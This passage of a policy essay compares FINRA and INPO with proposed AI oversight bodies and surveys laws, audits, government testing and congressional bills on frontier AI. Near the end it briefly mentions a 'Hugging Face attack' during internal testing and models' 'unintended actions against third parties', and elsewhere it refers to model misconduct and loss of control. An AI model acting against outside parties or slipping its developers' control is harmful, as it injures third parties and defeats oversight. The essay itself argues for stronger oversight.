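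Critics think FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than spend enough on compliance. In 2021 FINRA adopted a rule that lets it label the riskiest firms "restricted". SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers who sue brokers, so it is not neutral, but no label in a year is surprising for an industry with thousands of firms.

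FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that even this can fail through "composition drift", as the public governors acquire conflicts of interest. They propose that nobody with AI income fund the writing of standards, that companies fund shared testing equipment, and that public-interest organisations carry out the evaluations. Companies would also sign agreements covering both several years of funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

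Their proposal deals with the conflict of interest better than Hassabis's does. It is also harder to finance, because someone outside the industry would have to pay the experts, and AI companies can easily offer them more.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and that some of its findings would be secret for national security reasons. FINRA never had this problem. The paper recommends deciding in advance what the public, the company and the government would each see, because more tends to be kept secret when nobody has set limits.

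### INPO and the threat of a shared disaster

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its founders realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against the whole industry. The title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

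INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. Engineers and managers from other companies join its staff for about two weeks, watch people work, interview them and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the rating, but the chief executives of the other companies learn it, so a poor one embarrasses the chief executive responsible for the plant in front of peers.

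A poor rating can also cost a plant's owner money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, requires the plants it covers to belong to INPO and has considered their ratings when setting premiums. The plants' owners also own the insurer, so they would share the cost of an accident caused by a careless member.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with its own inspectors, can shut a plant down, and its use of that power made INPO's peer pressure much more effective at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The closure stopped the plant from earning money. INPO's president then wrote to the company's directors and blamed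 its senior management, and the chief executive soon left.

American plants have become far more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year. By the 2000s it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some credit, since it spread lessons from one plant to the others, but nobody can say how much, because over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, several poor plants closed, and owners had a strong financial reason to keep reactors running. INPO and the NRC have also both missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor.

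AI companies depend on each other's conduct to some extent, because a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. However, they compete much more directly than the nuclear companies of the 1980s did. Most of those had a local monopoly, so a plant manager could explain a better way to maintain pumps without losing a customer. An AI engineer might give away a commercial advantage by explaining how to train a better-behaved model.

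The comparison looks unfavourable for the planned AI authority:

| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public authority behind it | The SEC supervises it | The NRC regulates the same plants | None planned |
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary in law, but the insurer requires it | Undecided |
| Main penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | A poor rating, higher premiums and pressure from peers | Not set out |
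| What the public sees | Penalties and brokers' records | Very little | Not set out |

The AI authority could do useful work without penalties, for example by agreeing on how to count failures so that outsiders can compare companies. But FINRA and INPO each rely on a government agency that can put a firm out of business or close a plant. Their histories support the position of Steele (2026), who in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* accepts a limited role for self-regulation in AI, provided that public regulation covers the rest.

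### What existing laws require

The main laws on powerful AI models mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. They seldom require an outsider to agree that a model is fit for release.

| Law | Is outside review compulsory? | At what stage? | What does it cover? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | A report before or at release, plus regular summaries of risks from internal use | Catastrophic risk |
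| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | No | Much the same as SB 53 | Catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The code requires it, with exceptions, of companies that sign | Before a model goes on the EU market, with further assessment afterwards | Systemic risks, including some to fundamental rights |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

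New York's governor and legislature rewrote much of the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. The revised act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. That office could become an experienced public reviewer, but the law does not give it the job of approving models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Its code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The exceptions are understandable while evaluators are scarce, though a company could use them to avoid an inconvenient review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still show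 that they comply with the Act in some other way.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the European Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panel cannot stop a model, but it does not need that power as long as the Commission is willing to act. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

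The code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, including threats to fundamental rights. This comes closer to ethics than the American laws do, but it still concerns harm on a very large scale.

Heron is far too small a model for any of these reviews. The AI Act separately requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, and California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, has a similar rule. Heron's developer would therefore have a legal duty not to mislead users about this, but neither rule would require outside testing before the app went on sale.

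### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 showed the weakness of laws that hold companies to their own rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking one such law, SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's published framework required safeguards at that level against misconduct by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

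OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

OpenAI may have meant that all along, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results, so outsiders could not tell from public evidence. SB 53 lets the attorney general take a developer to court, but that is slow and happens after the model is on sale. An independent reviewer could have asked OpenAI to clarify the wording before the release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, cites developers' alleged reinterpretation of their own requirements as a reason for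 government to set compulsory standards, drawing on developers' expertise.

### Licensed verifiers and hired auditors

A state can license private organisations to examine AI developers, much as it licenses accountants. Kalkar and colleagues discuss these bodies, called independent verification organisations. The state decides what a verifier must be able to do and can revoke its licence if it does bad work. Illinois has so far gone furthest, by requiring yearly audits.

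Some proposals reward developers for taking part instead of forcing them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a defence against certain lawsuits if their models hurt someone. That could attract companies quickly, but if a developer were certified by mistake, an injured person might lose the chance of compensation. If developers could also choose their verifier, the most lenient one might get the most business. A state could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the pollution experiment in Gujarat.

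The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments over legal requirements. In September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitment is apparently not legally enforceable.

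Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and for reviews by their boards. A public deadline makes it easy to see which companies have failed to hire an auditor. But a company can still hire one it expects to be friendly, and there is little time to negotiate the kind of access that embedded evaluators have been seeking.

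Stock exchanges could also require reviews, since listed companies have to follow their exchange's rules. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that include a yearly independent examination and public reporting of companies' risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Companies that disliked the standards could list elsewhere, so the standards would have much more effect if the large exchanges adopted them too.

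### Government testing centres

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Companies generally give it access by agreement, and it cannot itself license or forbid a model. The UK's AI Security Institute is in a similar position. Both can use government expertise, including secret information about threats, to run tests that a private evaluator could not.

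A government test can become compulsory in practice even if no law requires it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written later that month, argues that it worked as a licensing system. The administration had stopped public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

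These interventions show that a government can hold back a leading developer's model within days, which few review boards have managed. But without a published standard, a developer cannot prepare for the test or appeal against the result. The public also cannot tell whether officials apply the same rule to every company or favour those they like.

Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. According to 李, some members of the group planning the private authority doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests. Those members work with the companies CAISI tests, but a staff shortage at CAISI would not be surprising, since those companies are competing for the same people.

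OpenAI wants CAISI to have a larger role. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can match its expertise and access. The company's June blueprint, analysed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would also write the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. A single national standard would save developers a lot of duplicated work, but it would also stop a state from adopting a stricter rule if the federal one proved too weak.

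### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go well beyond voluntary testing, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, none would override stronger state laws.

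| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | An advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest for companies to accept, but a regulator that can block models and has no binding standard to apply may have to argue over what "dangerous" means in each case. That could create the same uncertainty as the June order, although a statute would give the regulator a clear legal basis.

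Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for the regulator's decision before releasing a model, as drug companies do. The developer should bear that burden when its model could cause a catastrophe. But every vacancy at the regulator would lengthen the wait, and approval before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

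The SAFE AI Act deals best with that gap, since evaluators inside the company could watch a model long before its release. Unlike the assessors in OpenAI's pilot, they would work for the government, so the company could not end their contract. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might help victims like Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart.
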